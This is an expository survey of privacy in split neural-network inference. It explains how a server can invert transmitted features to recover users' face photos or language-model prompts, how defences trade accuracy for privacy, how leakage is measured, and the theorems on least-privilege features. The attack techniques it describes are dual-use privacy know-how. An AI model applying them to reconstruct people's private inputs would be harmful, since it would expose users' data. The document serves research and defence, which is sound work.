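# The privacy-utility trade-off in protecting a neural network's hidden features from inversion

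## What a split model sends to the server, and how inputs are recovered from it

Split inference runs one trained neural network on two machines. The network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The user's device runs the first few layers (the encoder) and sends their output (the features) to a server, which runs the remaining layers (the server model) and returns a prediction. Split inference is also called collaborative inference or split computing, and some papers use "activations" or "smashed data" for the features.

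A phone app might check whether the person in a photo is smiling. A photo of 48 by 48 pixels is 6,912 numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. The phone runs the network's first two layers, which are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image and records how well each filter matches at every position. One filter might match vertical edges, and another might match a light patch above a dark one. If each layer has 64 filters and keeps the resolution, the phone produces 64 grids of 48 by 48, or 147,456 numbers. It sends these to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns "smiling" or "not smiling".

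*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) gives practical reasons for splitting a network. Running the whole network on a small device would be slow and drain the battery, and the device might lack the storage. Sending all the raw data to the cloud takes bandwidth and exposes the data. The paper adds that designers can make the features much smaller than the input, though this takes work. As *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) notes, features are often larger than the input, as they are in the smile app.

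Keeping the photo on the phone doesn't make it private, because the features sent to the server can reveal what it shows. In the smile app, anyone who displays the grid of vertical-edge matches as an image will see something close to a line drawing of the face. Many engineers nevertheless assumed that the photo was private if it never left the phone. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, wrote that earlier work usually made this assumption, and set out to refute it. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, and Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, still describe it as a common view before arguing against it. Encrypting the connection doesn't protect the features from the server, because, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Partitioning for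 Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, it only protects them on their way there.

Hoefler and colleagues measured the leak on real face photos of that size. They cut ResNet-18, a standard image network, after its ninth convolutional layer and trained a second network to turn the features back into photos. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. A face-recognition system then compared each reconstruction with a gallery of 211 people, using a different photo of each, and ranked the right person first in 38.4% of cases, compared with 0.47% by chance. The second network may have been trained on other photos of the same people, which could inflate the figure. But in a test on a stripped-down version of the features, removing that overlap only lowered the rate from 24.5% to 20.8%.

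### The attacker

Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server. Its operator runs the agreed computation and returns correct predictions, but also keeps the features and tries to recover the user's input from them. He et al. assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the device and sees nothing of its computation except the features. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a current system, whose provider "follows the protocol but may be curious about user content".

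This is a mild assumption, which makes the attacks more worrying. The operator needs only what the phone sends in normal use and can run the attack months later on a stored copy, so the user has no way to notice. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also counts anyone who steals the features in transit as an attacker. A survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), separates such passive attackers from active ones, who send the device forged training signals to make its features easier to invert. These active attacks occur in split learning, where the device and server train a network together, so a user who only runs a finished network doesn't face them.

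Attackers also differ in what they know about the encoder. A white-box attacker has its weights, which is plausible because, as He and colleagues note, developers commonly deploy published models unchanged. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can obtain pairs of inputs and features, either by querying the encoder or in some other way.

Inversion reconstructs the whole input from its features, while attribute inference predicts a single property, such as the person's gender. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small networks to tell men from women in face photos, then trained another classifier to predict a different property from the features of the last hidden layer. On one set of photos, it predicted the person's race correctly 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common one. On another, with 500 people, it identified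 the right person in 34% of cases, against 1% by guessing. The classifier predicted race almost as accurately (61 to 62%) when every face in the gender network's training set was of the same race.

Those features came from the network's late layers, where the binary prediction is nearly computed and images are usually hardest to reconstruct. A defence can therefore blur the attacker's reconstructions while the features still reveal who is in the photo.

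According to *PATROL* (2023), "model inversion" first meant recovering confidential information about a model's training data, and researchers later extended the term to the inputs of a model in use. An attack on training data starts from a finished model and targets the people whose records trained it. Liu and colleagues say it typically recovers what a whole class looks like, such as a representative face. Feature inversion targets the user and recovers one particular photo, which was probably never in any training set. The smile network's weights don't depend on that photo, so the attacker needs the photo's features. For the same reason, a technique that hides individual training records doesn't by itself protect a photo the user takes next year.

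### Three ways to invert features

In their survey, Zhou and colleagues credit He and colleagues with the first systematic study of these attacks on split inference. The basic techniques are a few years older. Perera and colleagues trace them to work from 2015 and 2016, in which researchers inverted features to find out how much of an image a network retains.

One way is to search for an input whose features match the observed ones. Write $E$ for the encoder and $z$ for the features that the server received. He and colleagues look for the image $x$ that minimises

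$$\|E(x) - z\|^2 + \lambda\, TV(x).$$

The first term is the mismatch between the candidate's features and the real ones. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckled images because they are unlike natural photographs; $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search starts from a plain grey image and repeatedly makes small changes to all the pixels to lower the sum, for 500 steps if the encoder is shallow and 5,000 if it is deep. Calculating these changes requires the encoder's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

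He and colleagues tested inversion on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos of animals and vehicles, using a network of six convolutional layers followed by two other layers. When the network was split after the first layer, the reconstructions were nearly perfect (SSIM 0.996). The SSIM fell to 0.69 for a split after the fourth layer and 0.16 after the sixth. They treat anything under 0.3 as unrecognisable.

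They also found a way to search for the input without having the weights or submitting any inputs. The attacker trains substitute first layers until they classify images correctly when combined with the real server model, then inverts the substitute. With the cut after the first layer, the attack scored 0.91 if the attacker knew the layout of the original first layers and had their training images, but 0.16 with neither. With the cut after the fourth layer, every variant of the attack failed.

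The attacker can instead train a decoder, a network that maps features to images. This takes a collection of images $x_i$ and their features $E(x_i)$, and the training minimises the squared error between the decoder's output and the true image:

$$\min_g \sum_i \|g(E(x_i)) - x_i\|^2.$$

A black-box attacker can do this, and the trained decoder $g$ then inverts each new photo in a single pass. Its training images must resemble what users send, but they needn't be the network's own training data. With the cut after the fourth layer, He and colleagues got an SSIM of 0.69 using the original training images, 0.68 using other images of the same kind, and 0.29 using random noise. With the cut after the first layer, even noise gave a near-perfect score. Photos of strangers' faces should therefore be enough to attack an app that handles faces. Where suitable images are available, a decoder can also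 score higher than the search. On the face photos of Hoefler and colleagues, the decoder scored 0.84 and the search scored 0.52.

A plain decoder's weakness is that its reconstructions are blurry. Many slightly different photos can produce the same features, and the output with the lowest squared error is their average. If the features don't determine whether an eyebrow sits one pixel higher or lower, the decoder blurs it across both positions.

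Generative models get round this. They learn what photos look like from a very large number of images, and can produce realistic new ones. An attacker can restrict the search to images the generator can make, or can feed it the features and have it fill in the details they don't determine. Ren and colleagues took the second approach with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, in a black-box setting and with only about 4,000 pairs of images and features. A classifier correctly labelled 71% of the images they produced from features of an early stage of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and 37% of those from the last stage.

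Perera and colleagues compared their generative method with the decoding stage of Ren and colleagues' method, used on its own. They trained both on the features of a modern image network. The plain decoder's output was slightly closer to the true photo pixel by pixel, but a separate image classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the original for only 45% of its images, against 81% for the generative method. However, the generative method invents some of the detail. A mole or a line of small print in the reconstruction may be there only because it is plausible, and the attacker can't always tell which details to trust.

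None of this is special to photos. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reconstructs users' prompts from the features of split language models.

### Why hiding the input costs accuracy

To detect a smile, the server model needs to find the corners of the mouth. After two convolutional layers, the information about them is in the edge grids' numbers around the mouth, and a decoder uses those same numbers to draw the mouth. The phone can't send only "smile" and hold back "whose face this is", because the grids have no separate number for either. If the phone blurs the grids, both the drawing and the prediction get worse.

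Xia and colleagues describe an ideal encoder that would map all smiling photos to one point and all unsmiling photos to another, so that the features carried only the answer. The operator would still learn whether the user smiled, which no encoder can prevent if the server is to give the answer. Real features form a cloud around each point. The gap between the clouds separates smiling from unsmiling photos, and the spread within a cloud holds the details that distinguish photos with the same answer. If the gap is much wider than the spread, noise can hide those details and leave the answer readable. But Xia and colleagues call it "exceedingly challenging" for a lightweight encoder to remove all the unneeded information while keeping what the task requires. After two layers, a smiling and an unsmiling photo of the same person probably have more similar features than photos of two smiling strangers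 do. In that case, noise strong enough to hide the person's identity would hide the smile first.

Running more layers on the phone would help, up to a point. Liu and colleagues start from the information-theory result that processing cannot add information about the input, so each further layer can only preserve or lose it. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) therefore treats a first device with a shallow network as the most exposed. But the loss can be slow, especially in residual networks such as ResNet, whose layers pass along a copy of their input with their output. A longer encoder also uses up the time and battery that splitting was meant to save. Song and Shmatikov's gender networks kept identity information in their features through the last hidden layer, so depth alone doesn't guarantee the separation that Xia and colleagues describe.

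How much utility a defence sacrifices depends on how much surplus information the encoder leaves in the features and how selectively the defence can remove it. The simplest defence is to add random noise to the features before the phone sends them, but *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) says this "inevitably degrades inference accuracy". The phone can also delete part of the features, for example by sending only the largest values. Developers can train the encoder against a simulated attacker, so that it learns features from which that attacker reconstructs inputs poorly, or train it with a penalty based on a statistical estimate of how much the features reveal about the input. They can also split the network at a deeper layer. Cryptographic methods let the server compute on numbers it cannot read, and secure hardware isolates the computation from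 the server's operator. These two mainly require more computing time or special equipment, while the other defences mainly reduce accuracy.

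## How privacy and usefulness are measured

In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the defender tries to raise the attacker's reconstruction error while preserving the model's predictive performance. Researchers need a metric for each aim, and their choice of metrics can determine whether a defence looks successful.

### Utility

For a classifier, the loss of usefulness is usually measured as the drop in accuracy. If the smile app classifies 92% of test photos correctly without a defence and 89% with it, the defence lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Both figures must come from the same test photos, or the difference will also reflect differences between the photos.

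The loss also depends on how hard the test is. In *DecoyFace*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight defences for split face recognition, including their own. On LFW, an easy and widely used set of face pairs, accuracy ranged from 99.08% to 99.82%, so every defence seemed to lose little accuracy. On the harder IJB-B set, the system accepted between 75.22% and 94.00% of genuine matches when its threshold let through only one impostor in 10,000. AdvFace, one of the defences, was half a percentage point behind the best on LFW and almost 19 points behind on IJB-B. The comparison has no undefended network, so it ranks the defences but doesn't show how much accuracy each one loses.

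Open-ended text has no single right answer, so *What Does the Server See?* uses a judging model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to grade each reply from 0 to 4 on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The five grades are then averaged. This average can be too generous to replies that are fluent but wrong. When the researchers deleted the smallest 90% of the feature values from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, its replies scored 0.07 for correctness and 0.13 for completeness, but 3.43 for clarity and 3.48 for style. The average was 1.62, although the replies were almost entirely wrong. A gap of a few tenths between two defences also means little, because the grades are noisy. When the researchers raised the variance of random noise in the features a hundredfold, the correctness grade rose from 2.05 to 2.49, although more noise is unlikely to have made the answers more correct.

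Neither accuracy nor a judge's grade reflects how long the defence takes to run. The same paper proposes PriPert, which also deletes feature values but chooses them by how much removing them should disrupt reconstruction. PriPert needed 4.37 seconds of client-side processing per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1.03 seconds for adding noise. Those times come from a powerful desktop graphics card, and a phone would be slower. But deleting values leaves less data to send, which can shorten the delay.

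The memory and retraining that a defence requires can also matter. The defence in *DecoyFace* replaces parts of a user's features with parts from a bank of 5,000 other faces. Each face has 200,704 feature values, so storing the whole bank on a phone at 32 bits per value would take about 4 gigabytes. Developers must also retrain the server model to work with the altered features. They can add noise to an existing model's features without retraining it, although accuracy may suffer.

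### Leakage

The simplest measure of an image reconstruction is mean squared error (MSE). For a true image $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, each with $d$ pixel values,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a closer reconstruction. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the formula, as *MAUI* (2025) gives it, is

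$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}).$$

An MSE of 0.0014 corresponds to a PSNR of about 28.5 dB. The typical pixel is off by $\sqrt{0.0014}$, or 0.037, which is hard to see. An MSE of 0.0336 corresponds to about 14.7 dB, with a typical error of 0.18.

Converting between MSE and PSNR requires knowing the pixel scale. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) reports an MSE of 0.010 and a PSNR of 27.89 dB, but on a scale from 0 to 1 that MSE would correspond to 20 dB. A scale from −1 to 1 would give 26 dB, and averaging the PSNR image by image could account for the remaining difference. Comparing that MSE with one from a paper using the 0-to-1 scale would make the attack look much weaker than it was.

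The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. For patches $a$ and $b$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The $\mu$ terms compare brightness, and the $\sigma$ terms compare contrast and pattern. The score for the image is the average over its patches. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained image network and measures the distance between their hidden features, so a lower score means a closer match.

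For text, token precision is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that are correct, and token recall is the share of the original's tokens that the attacker recovered. ROUGE-L also accounts for order by using the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a user writes "my father has lung cancer" and the attacker recovers "my father has cancer". If each word is one token, precision is 100% and recall is 80%. "My father has lung" would score the same on all three measures, although it leaves out the illness.

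For attribute inference, the raw success rate needs a baseline. Song and Shmatikov's attacker beat guessing by 19 points on race (62% against 43%) and by 33 points on identity (34% against 1%). Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives about a third in both cases, but dividing the success rate by the guessing rate gives 1.4 for race and 34 for identity. A paper should therefore report both rates so that readers can choose how to compare them. A stricter baseline is the best guess from the correct task label alone (the fundamental leakage), because a server that receives the label "smiling" can infer something about any attribute correlated with smiling.

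Researchers can measure how much of a person's identity remains in a reconstruction with a gallery search, as Hoefler and colleagues did, or by testing whether a recognition system accepts the original and the reconstruction as the same person. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a metric for the second test, the equal error rate, which is the system's error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common. An effective defence raises it towards 50%, the rate expected by chance.

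All these scores depend on which attack the researchers ran. Researchers can also use Fisher information and conditional entropy to bound or estimate the error of attackers in general, and maximal leakage bounds how much the features can help someone guess any property of the input.

### Whether the scores track recognition

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) notes in general terms that a high MSE can accompany a serious leak and a low MSE a harmless one. Suppose an attacker reconstructs a face perfectly except that every pixel is too bright by 0.183. The MSE is 0.0336 (a PSNR of 14.7 dB), but anyone who knows the person will recognise them. If the only flaw is instead a smudge over the eyes, covering 3.5% of the image with a typical error of 0.2, the MSE falls to 0.0014 (28.5 dB), though the person may be harder to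 recognise.

A distorted reconstruction can still reveal who the person is. MinusFace and FracFace are meant to make reconstructions fail, and images reconstructed from their features do look distorted. Ren and colleagues trained a decoder against each defence, reconstructed the LFW faces, and used a separate recognition system to find the closest person in a gallery. Among reconstructions in which a detector found a face, the match was correct for 83.6% under MinusFace and 96.0% under FracFace. They were testing rivals to their own defence and had to rebuild FracFace from its published description, so the FracFace figure may be unfair.

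These match rates cover only reconstructions in which a detector found a face. It found one in 87.0% of the MinusFace reconstructions and 60.2% of the FracFace ones. As a share of all photos, correct matches are 73% for MinusFace and 58% for FracFace, which reverses the ranking. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) also tests identity separately from image quality and counts only reconstructions with a detectable face.

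In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) compared the image metrics with human judgement. They attacked 14 classification models on each of five image datasets. For faces, they took 100 reconstructions per model, showed each to five people beside an original photo, and asked whether both images were of the same person. They then ranked the 14 models by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and again by each metric's average score.

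On faces, PSNR ranked 71 of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 models in the same order as the human judges and 20 in the opposite order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.56). MSE and SSIM did slightly worse, at 0.55 and 0.53, and LPIPS scored 0.45. The pixel measures are therefore informative, but choosing the safer of two models by PSNR would give the wrong answer for more than a fifth of the pairs. The reconstructions came from training gradients (the signals used to update a network's weights) rather than from features in use, and the errors that make images hard for people to recognize may differ between the two.

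Researchers often recommend LPIPS as closer to human perception, and Hwang and colleagues call it a better proxy for meaning than MSE. In the human comparison, it did better than MSE on photos of dogs (0.39 against 0.27) but worse on faces. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, did worst on faces. It matched human judgments on only 50 of the 91 pairs, barely better than chance. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) nevertheless recommends FID over MSE for split learning, citing evidence that hand-crafted metrics track human perception poorly. FID is a poor choice for faces because it doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so a set of realistic portraits of the wrong people could score well.

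Sun and colleagues also trained their own metric, SemSim, on the human answers. Its correlation on faces was 0.69, even though they trained it without the face answers.

An automatic recogniser can overstate an attack's success by matching reconstructions to the target when people see no match. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that recover training data. Researchers usually count such an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same people, identifies the target. Four people rated 300 reconstructions, and the analysis used the 215 on which at least three agreed. Measured against those ratings, the classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7%. A general-purpose multimodal model, asked whether the images showed the same person, had a rate of 15.1%, although another of the paper's tables gives 22.9% for its wrong matches.

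The attacks search for an image that the target classifier assigns to the right person. They can find patterns that mean nothing to a human but fool other classifiers trained in the same way. In one test, a second classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that didn't resemble the target, but only 0.9% of ordinary photos of strangers.

The choice of evaluator also changed which defence looked best. With the usual classifier, the attack's success rate was 34% against the TL defence and 43% against both RoLSS and TTS. With the multimodal model, the rates were 25% for TL, 19% for RoLSS and 18% for TTS. Searches for matching features might produce similar false matches, since they also adjust an image until a network gives the required output. *DiffMI* (2025) therefore scores identity with recognisers that were not used in the attack, and *How Private is Private?* (2026) averages over several.

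### Comparing two defences

Most defences have an adjustable strength, and each setting gives one measurement of utility and one of leakage. Suppose defence A leaves 89% accuracy and a reconstruction PSNR of 14 dB, while defence B leaves 91% and 17 dB. This doesn't show which is better, because B at a higher strength might give 89% accuracy and a PSNR of 12 dB. Researchers therefore vary the strength of each defence and plot a trade-off curve of utility against leakage. If one defence leaks less at every level of utility, it is better under that test. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much accuracy the application needs.

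*What Does the Server See?* reports enough measurements to show this. The table gives the judge's average grade for Qwen3-0.6B's replies to general questions and the same white-box attack's precision in recovering the prompts. Level 1 is the weakest setting and level 5 the strongest.

| Level | Noise: grade | Noise: precision | Deleting smallest values: grade | Deleting smallest values: precision | PriPert: grade | PriPert: precision |
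|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 99.8% | 3.13 | 99.7% | 3.22 | 88.6% |
| 2 | 3.14 | 99.7% | 2.77 | 99.4% | 3.11 | 59.9% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 99.4% | 2.36 | 92.9% | 2.92 | 37.3% |
| 4 | 2.64 | 94.5% | 1.84 | 69.6% | 2.63 | 18.0% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 3.6% | 1.62 | 27.8% | 2.34 | 3.5% |

PriPert does better than noise against this attack at both level 4 and level 5. At level 4, the two leave replies of almost equal quality, but the attack's precision is 94.5% against noise and 18.0% against PriPert. At level 5, the attack's precision is almost equal against both, but the replies are graded 0.54 with noise and 2.34 with PriPert.

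The levels happen to line up there, but they have no common meaning. Level 4 is a noise variance of 0.1 in one case and the deletion of 70% of the values in the others. Someone who compared level 4 noise with level 5 deletion would find deletion far more private, but might miss that its quality was also a full grade point worse. The table doesn't show whether noise or simple deletion is better at a grade of about 1.8, because the noise variance rises tenfold between levels 4 and 5, and both quality and leakage drop sharply somewhere in between.

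The attacker must also be the same for both defences, with the same knowledge, training data and computing time. Even in a fair comparison, a weak attacker can make every defence look good. Training the decoder of He and colleagues on random noise instead of suitable images could more than halve its SSIM on undefended features, and this drop could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defence. The kind of attack can also change which defence looks safer. FracFace was safer than MinusFace against the plain decoder used by Ren and colleagues, but when they replaced it with a generative one, correct matches fell to 30% of all photos for MinusFace and only to 53% for FracFace.

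### Averages and exposed individuals

An average error can hide a serious privacy loss for one person. If an attacker reconstructs the photos of 100 users with an MSE of 0.0336 each, the average error corresponds to a PSNR of 14.74 dB. If the MSE for one user falls to 0.0014, giving the attacker an almost perfect photo of that person, the figure rises only to 14.78 dB.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) measured how averages can hide the exposure of individual records in membership inference, where an attacker guesses whether a record was in a model's training set. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, the attack detected 4% of members across the population, but its detection rate for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%. The paper also describes a deliberately absurd defence, "name and shame", which exposes one record completely.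 Its average privacy score improves as the dataset grows, even though that record remains fully exposed.

Averages over the words of a prompt can mislead in the same way. Under PriPert at level 4, the attack's precision was 18.0% on general questions and 26.5% on medical ones. The researchers attribute this to distinctive medical terms being easier to recover than common words. If so, the average understates how often the attack recovers the words a patient would most want to hide. On one general question about why people enjoy horror films and roller coasters, the level 4 reconstruction was mostly gibberish but still contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast".

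### What a reported trade-off must state

To interpret a reported trade-off, a reader needs:

- the utility and leakage of the undefended model on the same test data, with the baseline guessing rate for any attribute or identity test;
- results at several strengths, close enough together to compare defences at equal utility, with the variation between repeated runs;
- the added device time, memory, transmission and retraining;
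- the attacker's knowledge of the encoder and the defence, its training data and computing time, and whether the researchers retrained it for each setting;
- the exact metrics, including the pixel scale, the size of any gallery, the recogniser used, and how the researchers counted reconstructions with no detectable face;
- the spread of leakage across individuals, including the worst cases.

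## Theorems on whether useful features can be free of leakage

Suppose the only thing users of the smile app want to hide from the server is their gender. Let $X$ be the photo, $Y$ its correct label (smiling or not), $S$ the secret and $Z$ the features. An encoder that adds noise can produce different features from the same photo, so the theory describes the encoder by the probability $P(z|x)$ that photo $x$ produces features $z$. Results stated in these terms hold for every encoder, regardless of its architecture or training.

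### One chosen secret

The mutual information $I(S;Z)$ is the average amount by which seeing the features reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. It is zero exactly when the features are statistically independent of the secret, so that they don't help anyone guess it. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, used it to define the privacy funnel. This is the problem of finding the encoder that leaks least about the secret while keeping at least $R$ bits of information about the input:

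$$\min_{P(z|x):\; I(X;Z)\,\ge\, R} I(S;Z).$$

They also proved that the features can raise the chance of guessing the secret by at most $2\sqrt{2\,I(S;Z)}$, where the mutual information $I(S;Z)$ is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The square root makes this a weak guarantee, since a leak of just 0.01 nats allows a rise of up to 28 percentage points.

The privacy funnel doesn't quite fit split inference because its measure of utility includes all information about the photo, even the details that an inversion attack needs, whereas the smile app only needs information about the smile.

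Perfect privacy means that the features carry some information about the input and none about the secret. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give the exact condition for it, which they take from earlier work. For each possible input, the probabilities of the secret's values given that input form a column of numbers. Perfect privacy is possible if and only if these columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. They always are when the input has more possible values than the secret.

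Their example has a yes-or-no secret and an input with four values. Call the values A, B, C and D. They make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of cases, and the secret is "yes" in 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% of those cases, which averages to 46.25%. The device sends one of three messages:

- message 1 for 94.2% of the As and 90.7% of the Bs;
- message 2 for the remaining As and all the Cs;
- message 3 for the remaining Bs and all the Ds.

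Message 1 therefore comes from an A 67.5% of the time and from a B 32.5% of the time, so the chance of "yes" after seeing it is $0.675 \times 0.3 + 0.325 \times 0.8 = 46.25\%$. The other two messages also give 46.25%, so the receiver learns nothing about the secret but gets 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in the input.

A photo has vastly more possible values than a person's gender, so an encoder that hides gender perfectly and still conveys some information about the photo must exist, at least if pixels take a finite number of values. But finding it with the theorem's method requires the exact probability of each gender for every possible photo, which nobody knows. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the encoder will be small enough to run on a phone.

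The answer can differ for continuous quantities. If the input and the secret are correlated numbers with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, Rassouli and Gündüz prove that an encoder that sees only the input can't send any information about it without leaking some about the secret. An encoder that also sees the secret can avoid the leak, for instance by subtracting the part of the input that the secret predicts. A phone could try this with an age or gender that its owner has typed in.

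Exact independence may also be more than a user needs. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) shows that, under a mild condition, an encoder that processes many samples together can release useful information while leaking arbitrarily little about the secrets. This result doesn't help much when an app has to respond after each photo.

### When the secret correlates with the task

The server has to predict whether the person is smiling, so the features must carry information about the smile, not just something about the photo. Features that are independent of gender can do this only if some reweighting of the photos would change the share of smiles without changing the share of women. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) studies this version of the problem and gives an algorithm for when the total information in the features is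 also limited.

If women in the photos smile more often than men, hiding gender completely must cost some accuracy. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a lower bound on that cost for a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no secret. They define the attacker's advantage, $\text{Adv}$, as the largest difference any attacker can achieve between the rate of guessing "woman" for women and the rate of guessing "woman" for men. It is 0 if the features reveal nothing about gender and 1 if they reveal it completely. Let $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ be the app's error rates on men and women, and let $d$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' label distributions, which is 0 if men and women smile equally often and 1 if all of one group smile and none of the other do. Then, as long as $\text{Adv}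 \le d^2$,

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d - \sqrt{\text{Adv}}\right)^2.$$

Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men smile. Then $d^2$ is about 0.029, and if the features reveal nothing about gender, the two error rates must add up to at least 1.5 percentage points.

The actual loss of accuracy is much higher. If the features are independent of gender, the app must answer "smiling" equally often for men and women. The true rates differ by 20 points, so the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 points. The bound of Zhao and colleagues is correct but loose here, which makes it a poor estimate of how much accuracy a defence will lose. If the two groups smile equally often, both calculations give zero, and the theory no longer implies a trade-off between hiding gender and detecting smiles.

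### From one secret to every secret

A developer might hide gender from an operator who wants to know the user's identity or mood. Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) give nearly this example in *Variational Leakage* and argue that a designer who doesn't know the attacker's target should limit the total information in the features rather than hide one attribute.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure for this situation. Maximal leakage compares an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute with the features to the chance without them, and takes the attribute for which the ratio is largest:

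$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z) = \sup_{S} \log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ without } Z]}.$$

A leakage of 1 bit means that seeing the features can at most double an attacker's chance of correctly guessing any discrete property that depends on the photo, including one that is partly random.

Searching through all possible attributes looks hopeless, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer has a simple form:

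$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z) = \log_2 \sum_z \max_x P(z|x).$$

No attribute can exceed this value, because the features are never more likely given a value of the attribute than given the photo most likely to produce them. To construct an attribute that reaches it, one can divide each photo's share of the total probability into shards, all equally likely, and use the shard's number as the attribute. Every shard is equally hard to guess without the features, but an attacker who has them can guess a shard of the photo that best explains them.

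A device that sends a one-bit answer by a fixed rule has a maximal leakage of 1 bit. If it flips the answer at random 10% of the time, the sum is $0.9 + 0.9$, and the leakage falls to $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits. Each photo in the smile app has 6,912 8-bit values. If any combination of pixel values is possible and every photo produces different features, an undefended encoder leaks all 55,296 bits of the photo.

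Maximal leakage also reveals failures that average reconstruction error does not. Issa and colleagues discuss a scheme that sends a string of random bits either unchanged or with every bit flipped, with equal probability. For a black-and-white image, that means sending the image or its negative. An attacker's best reconstruction has half its pixels wrong on average, which is as bad as guessing, yet the attacker can recover the image exactly in two attempts. The maximal leakage in bits is only one less than the number of pixels.

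### The least-privilege theorem

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. Several researchers suggested that features could likewise contain only what the task needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) defined this idea precisely in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* and proved that, under one assumption, useful features can't satisfy it.

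Their definition doesn't count the fundamental leakage, which is what an attacker could infer from the correct label alone. In one set of face photos, for example, people had labelled men "attractive" less often than women, so a correct answer to "is this person attractive?" helps an attacker guess the person's gender, which users might not expect.

Let $\hat S(\cdot)$ be the best possible guess of an attribute $S$ from the information in brackets. The features satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $S$,

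$$\log_2 \frac{\Pr[S = \hat S(Z, Y)]}{\Pr[S = \hat S(Y)]} \le \gamma.$$

The denominator is the fundamental leakage, and the fraction is what the features add to it. The attribute may depend on both the photo and its true label. The theorem allows $\hat S$ unlimited computing power, so it does not apply to encryption, which relies on limits to what attackers can compute.

The theorem assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input, $P(y|x) > 0$. For example, even if a face has a broad grin, there must be some chance that the correct label is "not smiling". Utility is either the mutual information between the label and the features or the gain in accuracy, $\log_2(\text{accuracy}/\text{baseline})$, where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Under this assumption, features with utility greater than $\gamma$ by either measure can't satisfy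 the principle with parameter $\gamma$.

The proof uses maximal leakage. For an observer who already knows the label, the formula is the same except that the maximum runs only over photos possible given that label, and the result is the value for the worst label. If every label is possible for every photo, knowing the label rules out no photos, so the leakage is still $\mathcal{L}(X \to Z)$. Maximal leakage covers everything an attacker could try to guess from the features, including the label, so it can't be smaller than the utility. Therefore $\gamma$ can't be smaller than the utility either.

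### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a standard guarantee for data that people randomise before sending. An encoder satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $z$,

$$P(z|x) \le 2^{\varepsilon} P(z|x').$$

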